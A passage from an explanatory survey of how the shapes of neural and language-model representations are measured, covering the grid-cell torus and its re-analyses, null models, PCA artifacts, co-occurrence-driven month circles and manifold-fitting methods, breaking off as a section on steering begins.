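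Suppose a thousand points are spaced evenly around the same circle. Neighbours are only 0.006 apart, so the components merge and the loop appears almost at once. The loop disappears when the threshold reaches √3, or about 1.73, the side length of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle.

| | Seven points | Densely sampled circle |
|---|---|---|
| Components before the loop appears | Seven, up to a distance of 0.87 | One, from a distance near 0 |
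| Loop appears | 0.87 | Near 0 |
| Loop disappears | 1.95 | 1.73 |
| Lifetime of the loop | 1.08 | About 1.73 |

Both barcodes contain one long-lived loop, but the number of components distinguishes them. If each of the seven points were a tight cluster of a hundred activations, the barcode would have seven long-lived components, whereas the barcode of a filled ring would have one. The later appearance of the loop also suggests gaps between the clusters. Supporting a claim that activations form an unbroken ring therefore requires the component bars as well as the loop bars.

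The calculation also doesn't use labels, so seven weekdays in scrambled order around the circle would produce the same barcode as seven in calendar order. But a loop does rule out some arrangements. If all seven points were equally far from one another, every link and triangle would appear at the same distance, and there would be no loop.

A torus should have four long bars, one for its single component, two for its loops and one for its void. One loop runs around the tube, the other runs along it, and the void is the hollow inside.

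### The torus in recordings from rats

In 2009 there was still no proof of continuous attractors in the brain. *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells* (Burak and Fiete, 2009) suggested that grid cells could provide a clearer test than other systems, mainly through the correlations between cells. As with head-direction cells, the relationships between pairs of cells should stay the same from room to room. Kijung Yoon and colleagues reported evidence of this kind in 2013, and two studies in 2019 found that the correlations persist during sleep. These measurements limit the possible shapes of the population's activity but can't identify the actual shape, because each one involves only two cells.

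Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded enough cells at once to look directly for the shape of the population activity. They implanted silicon probes in three rats and recorded 7,671 neurons over four sessions. They sorted the grid cells into six modules by comparing firing maps, then excluded cells that also responded to head direction, because direction would add another dimension to the activity. This left 65 to 149 cells per module on the first recording day. The rats searched for food in a square arena 1.5 metres wide, ran on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, and slept in a small box with high walls.

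Each point in the analysis is the activity of one module at one moment. Gardner and colleagues smoothed the spikes over about 50 milliseconds and sampled the result every 50 milliseconds, leaving out waking moments when the rat was nearly still. They kept the 15,000 moments with the highest overall activity, reduced each to six numbers with principal component analysis, and thinned the set to 1,200 representative points. Six is also the number expected from theory, because a hexagonal pattern is the sum of three waves at 60° to one another, and tracking each wave takes a sine and a cosine. Without the reduction to six numbers, the torus was hard to establish firmly.

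To decide which bars were long enough to count, Gardner and colleagues built 1,000 shuffled datasets by shifting each cell's spikes by a different random amount of time. A shift preserves the cell's firing pattern but destroys its timing relative to other cells. In the open arena, all six modules had bars for one component, two loops and one void that were longer than every corresponding bar in the shuffled data. Gardner and colleagues call this threshold a heuristic, because statisticians have not settled how to test the significance of barcodes.

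The wagon-wheel track distorted the lattices of individual cells, but the torus remained. Gardner and colleagues used the two loops to give every moment a pair of angles as coordinates on the torus, then plotted where each cell fired. Most cells fired at a single location on the torus. Between the arena and the track, these locations moved by 31.5° on average, compared with 135.8° when the researchers shuffled the cells' identities. In each environment, position on the torus predicted the cells' firing better than position in the room did in at least five of the six modules. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers took the coordinates from the other environment and left out the cell whose firing they were predicting.

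Five of the six modules also had a torus in REM sleep, and four had one in slow-wave sleep. The cells stayed near the same positions on the torus, shifting by about 30° on average between waking and either kind of sleep. Module S1 showed no torus in either kind of sleep, possibly because it had too few usable cells (72). Module R1 showed no torus in slow-wave sleep when the analysis included all 111 of its cells, but did when the researchers kept only the 69 that fired in bursts. They chose this subset after seeing the first result, so the torus found in it is weaker evidence than the others.

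Gardner and colleagues argue that feedforward models can produce a torus, but only attractor models also predict that it will stay the same across environments and sleep, even as the activity of place cells in the hippocampus reorganises. They acknowledge that feedforward inputs may work alongside the attractor.

Yao and Yoon (2025), in *Topological Decoding of Grid Cell Activity via Path Lifting to Covering Spaces*, used these coordinates to reconstruct an animal's route from the activity of a single module. They unrolled its path on the torus onto a plane, continuing the path in the neighbouring tile whenever it crossed an edge. The method used no information about the animal's actual position. Its reconstructions matched short stretches of the real route, apart from an overall shift, rotation, stretch or slant, but small errors accumulated and could distort longer routes.

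### Stricter tests of the same recordings

A torus and a hollow sphere with a circle attached on either side (the "Mickey Mouse" shape) both have one component, two loops and one void, so they produce the same four bars. *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?* (Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes them with a test called persistent cup-length. The test uses the cup product, an operation from algebraic topology that combines two loops to determine whether they jointly account for a surface. On a torus they do, because moving around both loops independently covers the whole surface. On the Mickey Mouse shape, the product of the loops is zero because the void belongs to the sphere.

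Ivshina and colleagues applied the test to 27 datasets from Gardner and colleagues' recordings and detected a torus in 17 of them. They call the datasets "modules", but all 27 come from the same six modules, recorded under different conditions and, for one rat, on two days.

| Condition | Datasets | Four long bars, in Gardner and colleagues' analysis | Torus detected by cup-length |
|---|---|---|---|
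| Open arena | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Wagon-wheel track | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| REM sleep | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Slow-wave sleep | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| All | 27 | 24 | 17 |

Seven of the ten failures came from sleep, which provides the strongest argument for an attractor. However, the test is sensitive to sampling and can miss a real torus, so a failure is not evidence of some other shape. On a simulated torus with heavy noise, it succeeded in none of the trials with 150 points and in 80% of those with 250. Ivshina and colleagues used only 500 of the 1,200 points in each dataset, and they suggest that low cell counts, mixed cell types or this subsampling caused most of the failures. Two waking datasets failed for a more specific reason. All four long bars were present, but the void appeared only after the longest loop had filled in, so the features never existed together at any one distance.

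The Mickey Mouse shape is also unlikely to explain the recordings as a whole. On that shape, the two angles could never vary at the same time, because a point on one circle has a fixed position relative to the other. Gardner and colleagues found that both angles varied at the same time as the rat crossed the arena, along directions 60° apart, as a hexagonal lattice predicts.

In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) raise another challenge. They accept the torus but dispute its cause. They replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a barcode resembles that of an ideal torus, then shifted every spike in the open-arena recordings by a small random time. The score collapsed once the typical shift passed a critical value, between 103 and 484 milliseconds depending on the module, but the cells' firing maps remained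 almost as hexagonal as before. The recorded torus therefore depends on the relative timing of spikes within a fraction of a second, which a map averaged over a whole session does not capture.

These critical times are close to the periods of two rhythms in the recordings, at about 8 and 4 cycles per second. To test whether rhythms could be responsible, di Sarra and colleagues simulated 75 cells with no connections between them. Each cell fired randomly at a rate set by the rat's position and a rhythm shared by all the cells. The resulting barcodes closely resembled those from real cells. Without the rhythm, a torus could still appear, but less consistently, and the void tended to appear only as the loops were filling in.

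The simulation shows that a torus in a waking rat does not require recurrent connections. Gardner and colleagues' shuffles could not have shown this, because shifting the spikes removes all coordination between cells, including any that comes from tracking the same position. Di Sarra and colleagues think their results fit feedforward models better, though they allow that an attractor might stabilise a pattern that forms in some other way. But their simulated cells receive the rat's position at every moment, so the model does not explain a torus in sleep. They also did not analyse the sleep recordings.

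The score for the real recordings also fell sharply when they replaced the 15,000 most active moments with 15,000 random ones. The evidence for the torus thus applies mainly to moments of high activity. At quieter moments, the population activity may leave the torus, or there may be too few spikes to tell where it is.

The derivation of the torus also assumes that every cell in a module has the same lattice spacing and orientation. *Robust variability of grid cell properties within individual grid modules* (2025) reports that both vary within modules, in recordings where others had already found the torus. For that reason, the researchers do not regard the variation as a direct challenge to attractor models. But because of it, the population does not return to exactly the same state after each lattice step, so the torus is an approximation.

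After the re-analyses, the torus remains well supported as a description of waking activity, but it is weak evidence for an attractor. For sleep, the preserved relations between cells are stronger evidence than the barcodes, because measuring whether two cells still tend to fire together does not require counting holes or depend on which 500 points an analyst keeps.

### What perturbation has tested

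Gardner and colleagues observed the torus without disturbing it, so they could not test whether the activity returns to it after a perturbation. In an earlier experiment, described in *Recurrent circuits within medial entorhinal cortex superficial layers support grid cell firing*, Zutshi, Fu and colleagues (2018) used light to perturb a group of excitatory neurons that connect to others nearby. Grid cells responded with brief increases and decreases in firing. During a short period of inhibition, their firing became less spatially accurate, and the accuracy recovered as firing rates returned to normal.

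This is evidence that grid cells take part in a connected local circuit, and the recovery is what an attractor would produce. But the cells' other inputs could also have restored their accuracy. The experiment measured the accuracy of grid firing, which cannot show whether the population left a torus or where it returned. A direct test would push a module to a known point, on or off the torus, and follow its state after the push ended, as Kim and colleagues did with the bump in the fly.

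*Inferring circuit mechanisms from sparse neural recording and global perturbation* (2018) proposes a less demanding experiment. Many circuits can produce the same grid firing, so recordings alone may not identify the right one. Experimenters would perturb the whole circuit, record a small sample of cells, and measure how far each pair's lattices shift relative to each other. Different mechanisms should produce different distributions of these shifts, so the experiment would distinguish between circuits without anyone having to control the population's exact state.

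### Persistent homology in language models

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) used barcodes to study how the overall shape of a language model's activations changes during fine-tuning, rather than to test whether one concept forms a loop. They fine-tuned four models, with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, on examples of helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture of the two. At intervals they saved a copy of the model, ran a fixed set of prompts through it, and recorded the activations in five layers at the last token of each prompt.

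The researchers measured how much the loop bars changed from one saved copy to the next. The change was greatest early in training. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data, significantly more of the change fell in the first third of training than when they shuffled the order of the copies. Simpler measures, such as the movement of the cloud's centre, also rose early in training, but they soon returned to their usual level while the loop bars kept changing.

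These results describe how a barcode changes and do not identify a particular shape. The prompts differed in many ways at once, so a loop among their activations would not correspond to a concept such as the day of the week. Testing for a feature manifold would require varying one concept and collecting many activations for each of its values. The two studies also made quite different choices at each step of the analysis.

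| Choice | Gardner and colleagues, grid cells | Malhotra and colleagues, language models |
|---|---|---|
| Points in each cloud | 1,200, thinned from 15,000 moments | 160 at a time, from 250 prompts |
| Distance | Based on the angle between points, after reduction to six dimensions | Straight-line distance between activations |
| Holes counted | Components, loops and voids | Components and loops |
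| Baseline | Random time shifts for each cell | Shuffled order of saved copies; random Gaussian points |

The choice of distance can create or remove a loop. Suppose a model represents the day of the week as a direction in a plane and the strength of the feature as a length, as in Chris Olah's account of features as rays. If the strength varies down to zero, the activations fill a disc, which has no loop. A distance based on angle ignores strength and recovers the circle. Straight-line distance is better if length is part of the value being studied. Because the right distance depends on the purpose, researchers who make a topological claim should state which distance they used and whether the result holds under a different one.

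### What a null model removes

Malhotra and colleagues also ran their method on pure noise, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction and matched to the real data only in the number of points and dimensions. The barcode contained about 238 loops. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random points are all nearly the same distance apart. When the threshold reaches that distance, links appear in an almost random order, and many rings of links close before triangles fill them in. A loop count is therefore poor evidence of structure unless the researcher also compares the loops' lifetimes with a baseline.

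The component bars in the noise were just as uninformative. Malhotra and colleagues summarised them with an entropy, which is highest when all the bars have the same length, and obtained about 5.07. This is the maximum for a cloud of 160 points, which has 159 finite bars (ln 159 ≈ 5.07). Values from the fine-tuned models were close to this maximum. Malhotra and colleagues concluded that no single summary of this kind carried the signal and relied on how 41 measures changed together.

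A difference between the barcodes of real activations and Gaussian noise would also be weak evidence of a meaningful loop. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others and gather in clusters, and either property could change a barcode without producing such a loop. A useful null model keeps ordinary properties like these and removes only the structure under test.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, shows how much can depend on this choice. The study used an AI system to propose and run 141 tests on transformers trained on gene activity in single cells. In the 12-layer model scGPT, Kendiukhov looked for loops among the representations of 350 genes. The first baseline shuffled each coordinate across the genes, which preserves the range of values but breaks up their combinations. The real representations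 had significantly more loop structure than the shuffled ones in 11 layers for lung tissue and in all 12 for two other datasets.

The second baseline linked each gene to its nearest neighbours and then rewired the links at random, keeping the number of links per gene. None of the 24 tests against this baseline was significant. Kendiukhov concludes that the loops are real but depend on exactly which genes are neighbours, and do not reflect a robust global shape. However, this baseline may be too strict, because random links form few triangles. A rewired graph can therefore contain many unfilled loops, and even a genuine ring might not exceed it in total loop structure.

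For the weekday circle, a suitable null model would be seven separate clusters with the same centroids and spread as the real activations. This null would reproduce the long-lived loop, so the loop could not count as evidence for a continuous ring. Evidence for a ring would be enough points between the real clusters to merge the components at a smaller distance than in the null. Shuffling the activations' coordinates would not test for a continuous ring, because it would destroy the clusters along with any ring.

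Detecting a torus in a language model would require an analysis that counts voids, which Malhotra and colleagues did not do. One possible place to look is text that mentions both a weekday and a month. The activation might be the sum of a point on a weekday circle and a point on a month circle, as in the additive mixture of manifolds that Bhalla and colleagues describe. If so, and if the circles lie in separate subspaces, the possible sums form a torus. This torus would come directly from two circular variables, unlike the one in grid cells. It would also count as two features under the definition that Engels and colleagues proposed, because the day and the month can vary independently. With only 84 combinations of day and month, researchers would again have to use the barcode to distinguish a filled surface from separate clusters.

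## Shapes that come from data statistics or from the fitting method

An orderly arrangement of activations can come from the statistics of text or from the method of analysis. Words that occur together tend to get similar activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) of smooth data produces wave-shaped components, which form arcs and loops when plotted against each other. Some fitting methods return a circle because the analyst specified one. Neuroscientists encountered versions of these problems earlier, and their controls carry over to language models with some changes.

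### Warnings from neuroscience

In a recording of many neurons under several experimental conditions, each neuron's activity changes gradually, some neurons tend to fire together, and similar conditions produce similar responses. Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) showed in *Structure in neural population recordings* that these familiar regularities can combine into a pattern across the whole population that looks like a new discovery. Shuffling the data would destroy the regularities along with the pattern, so they generated random datasets with the same averages as the recording and the same covariances across neurons, times and conditions, and measured the pattern in those. Earlier work had reported that activity in motor cortex follows simple dynamics during reaching, and the real motor cortex recordings had more of this structure than the random datasets.

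Shinn (2023), in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, showed that PCA can produce oscillations that are not in the data. Suppose a neuron produces one smooth pulse of activity per trial, with slightly different timing across trials. PCA describes every trial as a weighted sum of the same few patterns, and the most efficient patterns for building smooth pulses at many different times are waves. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, note that PCA of natural images produces waves for the same reason. They also give an example of three datasets with identical principal components: a single cloud of points, several overlapping clouds, and a drawing of a dinosaur.

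A random walk shows how this can create a shape. Suppose the walk takes many steps in a space with thousands of dimensions, each in a new random direction. PCA of the positions gives a first component that follows half a cycle of a cosine along the walk and explains about 61% of the variance, and a second that follows a full cycle and explains about 15%. Since cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. The parabola shows only that positions close together in the walk are also close together in space.

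Shinn found that ordinary cross-validation does not detect phantom oscillations, because the held-out data are just as smooth as the rest. A better check is to look for the oscillation in the raw signals, or to run the same analysis on artificial data that are equally smooth but contain no oscillation. Replacing PCA with a more specialised method may not help. Dyer and Kording point out that jPCA, a variant designed to find rotations in neural activity, has found them in data that had none.

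Modelling choices can also produce a shape. Several groups had trained neural networks to track an animal's position and found units with hexagonal firing patterns like those of grid cells. This seemed to explain why the brain has grid cells, since networks appeared to develop them by learning to track position. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained networks under a wide range of settings. Most learned to track position, but few developed grid-like units. The units appeared when the training targets encoded position using cells with a central region of excitation, a surrounding ring of inhibition and a suitable width. The width also set the spacing of the hexagonal pattern. The control is to vary every choice that the hypothesis leaves open and report how often the shape appears. For a language model, those choices include the layer,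 the prompt template and the token position.

PCA positions the seven weekday centroids using only the similarity between each pair of days. If the random datasets in Elsayed and Cunningham's control preserved those similarities, they would reproduce the weekday circle every time. The circle shows that days close together in the week have similar activations, but it doesn't explain why.

### How co-occurrence produces a circle

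Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the similarities to word counts. For any two words i and j, let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding them near each other in text, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their separate frequencies. The quantity

M(i, j) ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

is positive if the words appear together more often than chance would predict and negative if they appear together less often. Word embedding models, such as word2vec, learn one vector for each word from co-occurrence alone. Earlier work by Karkada and others had shown that these vectors encode the leading eigenvectors of the matrix M. If the vectors have enough dimensions, the dot product of two words' vectors approximately equals their entry in M.

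Karkada and colleagues then assume that, for words on a cycle, M(i, j) depends only on how far apart the two words are. January and March would have the same score as June and August. The consequences are easiest to see with four seasons and some invented scores:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Summer | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Autumn | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
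| Winter | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, which makes the matrix circulant. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per season, that the matrix only rescales when it multiplies the list. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue. This matrix has four eigenvectors:

- (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 10. It is the same for every season, so PCA removes it when it subtracts the average.
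- (1, 0, −1, 0), with eigenvalue 4. These are the cosines of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°.
- (0, 1, 0, −1), with eigenvalue 4. These are the sines of the same angles.
- (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 2. This pattern alternates from one season to the next.

Each season's coordinates are its entries in the eigenvectors, after each eigenvector is scaled to length one and multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. Spring is at (1.41, 0, 0.71), summer at (0, 1.41, −0.71), autumn at (−1.41, 0, 0.71) and winter at (0, −1.41, −0.71). The first two coordinates place the seasons in order around a circle and account for 80% of the variance. The third places them alternately above and below the plane of the circle.

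The circle also appears only if the scores fall with distance. If a season's score is a with itself, b with each neighbour and c with its opposite, the sine and cosine have eigenvalue a − c and the alternating pattern has a − 2b + c. The sine and cosine come first only if b is greater than c. If opposite seasons appeared together more often than neighbours, the alternating pattern would come first, and a plot of the first two components would put spring next to autumn.

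The argument works for a cycle of any length, because moving every word one place along leaves the matrix unchanged and waves keep their form when shifted. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, obtained a related result for physical systems on a regular grid whose statistics are the same at every position. For the twelve months, the waves are a constant, five sine–cosine pairs and one alternating pattern. Karkada and colleagues found that the scores for months fall roughly exponentially as the months get further apart. In that case, the waves that complete n cycles per year have variance proportional to 1/(1 + π²σ²n²), where σ sets how slowly the scores fall. The slowest pair therefore dominates a two-dimensional plot. The faster waves appear as bends in the third and higher dimensions, like the ripples that Gurnee and colleagues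 found in the curve for character counts.

Historical years do not form a cycle, so the same approach gives waves that do not complete whole cycles, and an open curve much like the random walk's arch. The approach also explains why linear probes can decode years, or the latitude and longitude of cities. A weighted sum of enough waves can approximate a straight line, so a probe can recover the year from a curved arrangement.

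The predictions matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and also the internal representations of large language models. Karkada and colleagues then tested the theory in a way that should have broken it. They took the co-occurrence matrix for 25,000 words and erased every entry that linked two months. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the correct order. (They left out "May", which has other meanings.)

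The missing information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so two months that share many such neighbours end up close together even if they never appear in the same sentence. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the months' order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. In Karkada and colleagues' model of this effect, the eigenvalues for the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, so erasing the 144 entries for pairs of months is a small disturbance by comparison.

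The proofs cover word embeddings, which give a word the same vector everywhere it appears, whereas a language model's activations depend on context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer, and the theory does not explain this change. Co-occurrence therefore explains well why a language model has a month circle, but it explains the circle's exact shape at a given layer less completely.

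### Correlated features in a crowded space

Karkada and colleagues' main results assume that the vectors have plenty of dimensions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studies how correlations between features affect superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In the usual account, features with overlapping directions interfere, so the network spreads the directions out and filters out the remaining interference. That account was developed mostly for features that occur independently, unlike months and seasons.

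Prieto and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. The network compressed the record to m numbers with a matrix W, expanded it with the same matrix transposed, and set negative results to zero. If fᵢ is the input for word i, and wᵢ is the direction that stands for it, the reconstruction before this last step is

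|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ

where bᵢ is a constant. The sum over other words is the interference. It is harmful if the other words are unrelated to word i, but it helps if they usually appear with it. "December" and "Christmas" had overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" contributed to reconstructing "Christmas". When all twelve months were present, their contributions nearly cancelled, and the network did not wrongly report "Christmas".

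With m = 1,000, the network's directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order. Prieto and colleagues found the same circle when they applied PCA to the twelve month columns of the raw data, so the network had learned an arrangement that was already present in the counts.

The circle also depended on the number of dimensions, m. As m increased, the months' directions became almost perpendicular and the circle disappeared, while the Roman numerals from one to ten stayed in an ordered arrangement. In a smaller experiment with twelve artificial features that were correlated in a cycle, the network arranged the features in a circle when m was below six and in opposing pairs when m was between six and ten. With twelve dimensions, all the features' directions were perpendicular. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights that is common in language models, favoured arrangements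 that used the correlations. Varying m resembles the control that Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete applied to grid-like units, and here too the shape depended on choices separate from the concept, such as the network's size.

### Whether a statistical origin makes a shape less real

One argument against treating such a circle as a real feature of the model is that so little is needed to produce it. PCA of word counts produces the circle without a model, and a larger autoencoder trained on the same counts loses it. If a plot of Wikipedia data would show the same circle, then finding it in Llama's activations is weak evidence about how Llama works. An auditor who took it as a sign of a mechanism for calendar reasoning would be mistaking a property of the text for a property of the model's computation.

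However, the word counts have their pattern because the year has seasons. Karkada and colleagues' erasure experiment suggests that the circle reflects this underlying variable and that the evidence for it is spread across the vocabulary. Much of a language model's learning consists of extracting such variables from text. Even if training produces a circle because it compresses the data well, other weights can later come to depend on it.

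Karkada and colleagues also suggest that grid cells may have a similar statistical origin. A network that learns to predict an animal's next position from its past routes could develop the waves that make up a hexagonal firing pattern. If this is right, a statistical origin would not distinguish the shapes found in language models from those found in brains.

Prieto and colleagues offer a way to identify shapes that don't depend on correlations in the data. They distinguish features that record the presence of something, such as the word "January", from features that record a quantity, such as an angle or a coordinate. Features of the first kind form a circle only if their correlations and the limited space cause them to. Features of the second kind can form a shape without such correlations, because plotting sine against cosine gives a circle and plotting longitude against latitude gives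 a map.

To demonstrate this, they trained one network on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, as hours do) and another to give the compass direction between two of the 1,000 largest US cities. Each pair of inputs appeared only once, so the inputs had no correlations to shape the representation. A circle and a map appeared anyway. Prieto and colleagues then removed parts of each representation:

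| Part of the representation kept | Accuracy, city directions | Accuracy, modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98% | 100% |
| Only the quantities (coordinates, or sines and cosines) | 93% | 94% |
| Everything except the quantities | 22% | 3% |

In these networks, the task produced the shape, and the network used it. Based on this contrast, Prieto and colleagues propose testing whether a shape matches how often its features occur together. A mismatch suggests that the shape has another source, but a match is harder to interpret because a circle of months could come from word counts and still be useful for calculating dates.

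The statistical explanation is therefore compatible with the claim that the features are arranged in a particular shape, but it makes that shape much weaker evidence that the model uses it to compute. For example, Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B has a month circle but adds months as ordinary numbers. This would be puzzling if the circle existed for the sake of the addition, but the statistics of text could produce the circle whether or not the model uses it to add.

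### Fitting a shape and discovering one

Researchers also differ in how much of the shape they specify before looking at the activations. The more they specify, the more the result may reflect their expectations. Researchers who specify less can still mistake other kinds of structure for a manifold.

| Method | What the analyst supplies | What it could falsely find |
|---|---|---|
| Averages joined by a spline | Labels and their order | A smooth loop through separate clusters |
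| Supervised multidimensional scaling | Labels and a list of shapes | A listed shape where none is right |
| Groups of sparse autoencoder features | A trained dictionary and a grouping rule | A manifold made of topics that occur together |
| Manifold Probe | Labels and a preference for smooth functions | A curve that includes content correlated with the concept |

The most common procedure is to average the activations for each label, apply PCA and draw a spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces, through the averages (centroids). A spline can pass through seven centroids in any order the analyst chooses, so its perfect fit at those points is not evidence for the curve. The plot can also look more convincing than it should, because seven equidistant centroids with no cyclic structure would still have a third of their variance in the first two components.

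Averaging can also hide structure. If "May" has one cluster of activations for the month and another for the verb, the average falls between them, where there might be no activations. Prompt templates make the concept stand out more than it would in ordinary text. To produce their plots, Bhalla and colleagues wrote sentences in which little changed except the concept's value, so the largest variation in the activations was likely to follow the concept. For a curve through the days of the week, one possible control is to fit it without Wednesday, measure how close it passes to Wednesday's centroid, and repeat with the days in scrambled orders.

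**Supervised multidimensional scaling.** Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, let several shapes compete. Each shape is a rule for the ideal distance d between two labels. For dates on a circle, with the year scaled to run from 0 to 1, the rule is

d = 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ))

where δ is the difference between the two dates. Dates half a year apart are then at a distance of 2, the diameter of a circle of radius 1. The method looks for a matrix W that maps the activations into three dimensions so that their distances match the ideal ones. It does this by minimising

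Σ (|W(xᵢ − xⱼ)|² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

over all pairs of activations x with labels y. A score called stress then measures the remaining mismatch on activations that were not used to fit W.

Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes: a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle, and clusters at equal distances from one another. The main experiments used three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and prompts about dates, times of day, durations, frequencies and historical events. Calendar dates formed a clear circle. The best shape for each kind of information was similar across models, but could change with the question at the end of the prompt.

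Including rival shapes is better than drawing a single curve, but the rivals are often hard to separate. For example, if a semicircle and a straight line have the same length, distances on the two shapes differ by at most about 11% for points up to half that length apart. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that scores are often close, so they repeated the analysis on many splits of the data and preferred a shape only if it had the best average score and differed significantly from every alternative. This shows that one shape consistently beats the others tested, but the true shape may not be among them.

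Concepts with few values pose a more basic problem. Seven weekday centroids in a space of thousands of dimensions will usually be linearly independent. If they are, some matrix W maps them exactly onto a circle in calendar order, and other matrices map them onto a straight line or onto a circle in scrambled order. Testing on new prompts may not reveal the problem, because new activations for Monday fall near the old Monday centroid. Leaving out whole days when fitting W and then seeing where W places them would be more informative. Dates and times are less vulnerable because they take many values. Even for these, the distances are only between labelled points, so a good fit cannot show whether activations occupy the space between neighbouring labels.

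Bhalla and colleagues wanted a method that needed neither labels nor a list of shapes. They first considered three ways the dictionary directions of a sparse autoencoder could represent a manifold. In what they call capture, a small fixed group of directions is active for every value and spans the whole manifold. In shattering, each direction covers its own section and is rarely active at the same time as the others. Dilution lies between the two, with many overlapping, partly redundant directions and no small group that accounts for the shape.

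Researchers trained autoencoders of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution, meaning that reconstructing a manifold took many more directions than the manifold had dimensions. In the case of calendar years, some directions responded to the final digit, and so became active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

The pieces therefore have to be grouped. Engels and colleagues grouped directions that pointed the same way, but directions that cover neighbouring sections of a curve need not be similar. Bhalla and colleagues instead used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It assigns each pair of directions a coupling J, which measures how much more or less likely one is to be active when the other is, after accounting for how often each is active and for the influence of all the other directions. Capture should produce positive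 couplings and shattering negative ones, so they looked for groups with strong couplings of either sign.

The couplings clearly separated nine directions from the manifolds for colours, days and temperature into their three groups. A simpler measure based on how often one direction is active given another also did so, but similarity of direction did not. Applied without labels, the method recovered temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a previously unreported group that appeared to track the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

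A manifold found without labels needs more checking than one found with them. The Ising model removes indirect associations, but topics that are directly associated in text may still be strongly coupled without being values of one concept. PCA could then make the group look like a manifold. If each topic overlaps with the next, the responses are smooth and shifted, which is the condition under which Shinn found phantom waves. Bhalla and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with a known answer, but every object in that test was a manifold, so it measured how well the method recovers manifolds but not how often it reports one in data that contain none. They call this kind of after-the-fact grouping "a workaround, not a solution", because directions that respond to several things blur the signal.

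The method can also miss an ordered quantity. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that dictionary directions in Google's Gemma models form an orderly family for bracket depth, the number of brackets still open. One direction is active only at depth zero, another rises steadily with depth, and others peak at particular depths. For the size of numbers, the tuning curves were erratic and formed no such family, even though linear probes decoded size accurately. PCA did not show a clear order for number size either, so the dictionary result may reflect a real lack of simple structure.

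**The Manifold Probe.** An ordinary linear probe for release dates has a fixed target, the year. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, lets the probe choose what to predict. It searches for a function f of the year z, along with weights w and a constant b, such that

f(z) ≈ w · x + b

for activations x. A penalty on curvature keeps f smooth. After finding the most predictable function, the probe looks for the next one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. It then uses regression to find the direction u along which the activations change with each function. The estimated manifold is the curve

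φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

where d is the number of functions kept.

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and the names of 17,381 places in the United States, with half of each set held out for testing. The most predictable function of time was close to the year itself, which agrees with earlier linear probes, but the model also encoded other functions. After a rotation to make the functions easier to interpret, five of them roughly separated the decades, and the weighted sums explained between 34% and 44% of their variance in the test data. For places, many of the functions picked out individual states. An ordinary probe for year, latitude or longitude would have missed this structure.

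The penalty ensures that the resulting curve is smooth, so its smoothness is not a finding. The wavy form of successive functions is not strong evidence either, because a smooth function that must be uncorrelated with all the earlier ones generally crosses zero more often than they do. The evidence comes from accurate prediction on the test data, which depends on having many examples. Modell notes that the method needs far more samples than the activation has dimensions, or a preliminary PCA to reduce the dimensions. The method suits the seven weekdays poorly, because any seven numbers define a function of the day and the penalty alone would determine the curve between them.

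The probe also requires the concept to be independent of everything else in the activation. If it is, the average activation for works released in year z equals φ(z) plus a constant. But disco songs cluster in the 1970s, so the average for 1977 may include the model's representation of disco. If so, the fitted time manifold would include it too, and the test data would not expose the error because they contain the same cluster. Fitting the probe to songs and testing it on books would be a stricter check, since a curve that predicts the dates of both is less likely to depend on musical genre.

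## What steering along a manifold shows about cause

A circle that comes from word statistics could still affect a model's answers, and steering experiments can show whether it does. Their results can support the causal-content claim, or a stronger claim that the order and spacing of the points also influence what the model does, which could be called causal shape. An experiment can establish causal content without testing causal shape.

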